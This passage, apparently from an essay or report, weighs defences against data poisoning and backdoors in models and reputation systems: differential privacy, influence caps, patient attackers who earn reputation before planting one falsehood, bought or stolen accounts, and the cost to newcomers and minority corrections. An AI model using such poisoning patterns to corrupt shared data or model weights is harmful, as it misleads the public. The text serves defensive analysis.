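Later tests on neural networks gave mixed results. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reviews an early attempt that gave some protection against certain kinds of poisoning but did poorly against backdoors. It also cites Jagielski and Oprea, who argued that differential privacy alone can't defend against poisoning. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but needs more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate for everyone.

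### Patient attackers and bought accounts

An attacker can earn trust with honest contributions and then use it to plant one lie. The Influence Limiter makes attackers do nearly as much good beforehand as they later do harm, but it measures both in prediction errors and treats all predictions alike. An account that started with a reputation of 0.001 could earn full influence by reporting 31 closing times correctly, then use it to overturn one prediction completely. If that prediction is about whether a medicine has been recalled, the harm to the public outweighs the benefit of the correct closing times. An operator could keep a separate reputation for each subject, but honest people would then have to start again whenever they moved to a new one.

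An attacker with money can skip the wait by buying an account that someone else has built up. The bound still holds over the account's whole life, but the seller's good contributions let the buyer do nothing but harm. Stealing an account has the same advantage, since an impostor like those at Instagram would gain the owner's reputation along with her messages. A service could lower an account's influence for a while after its email address or password changes, but this would also penalise owners who had just recovered their accounts.

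Waiting periods mainly hinder attackers who are in a hurry. They work better when they apply to the change as well as to the account, because someone else can then object before the change takes effect. Users' ratings also have no effect until the company trains its next model, but the public can't see them and so can't object.

### Newcomers and minorities

The logarithmic loss that Resnick and Sami calculated is small for someone who rates hundreds of things, but nearly total for the baker if she only ever corrects her own closing time, because her first report, the most restricted one, would be her only one. The system should check whether her report came from the bakery's verified account instead of relying on her reputation. Proof that it did would justify believing the report immediately, as long as nobody had hijacked the account.

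Capping each contributor's influence also delays corrections from people who know something few others can confirm. Differential privacy limits the effect of one person's rating whether it is true or false, so a model trained this way can barely learn a fact that only one person reported. Community Notes similarly delays true corrections that one side dislikes. Raising the threshold for showing a note would stop more false notes, but it would also delay more of these corrections.

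*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist and a minority doesn't need the majority's approval. But the protocol is for people deciding whether to deal with one another, where each group can reach its own conclusion. A map listing or a chatbot's weights are the same for everyone, so a minority's true correction still has to get past the cap before anyone else benefits from it.
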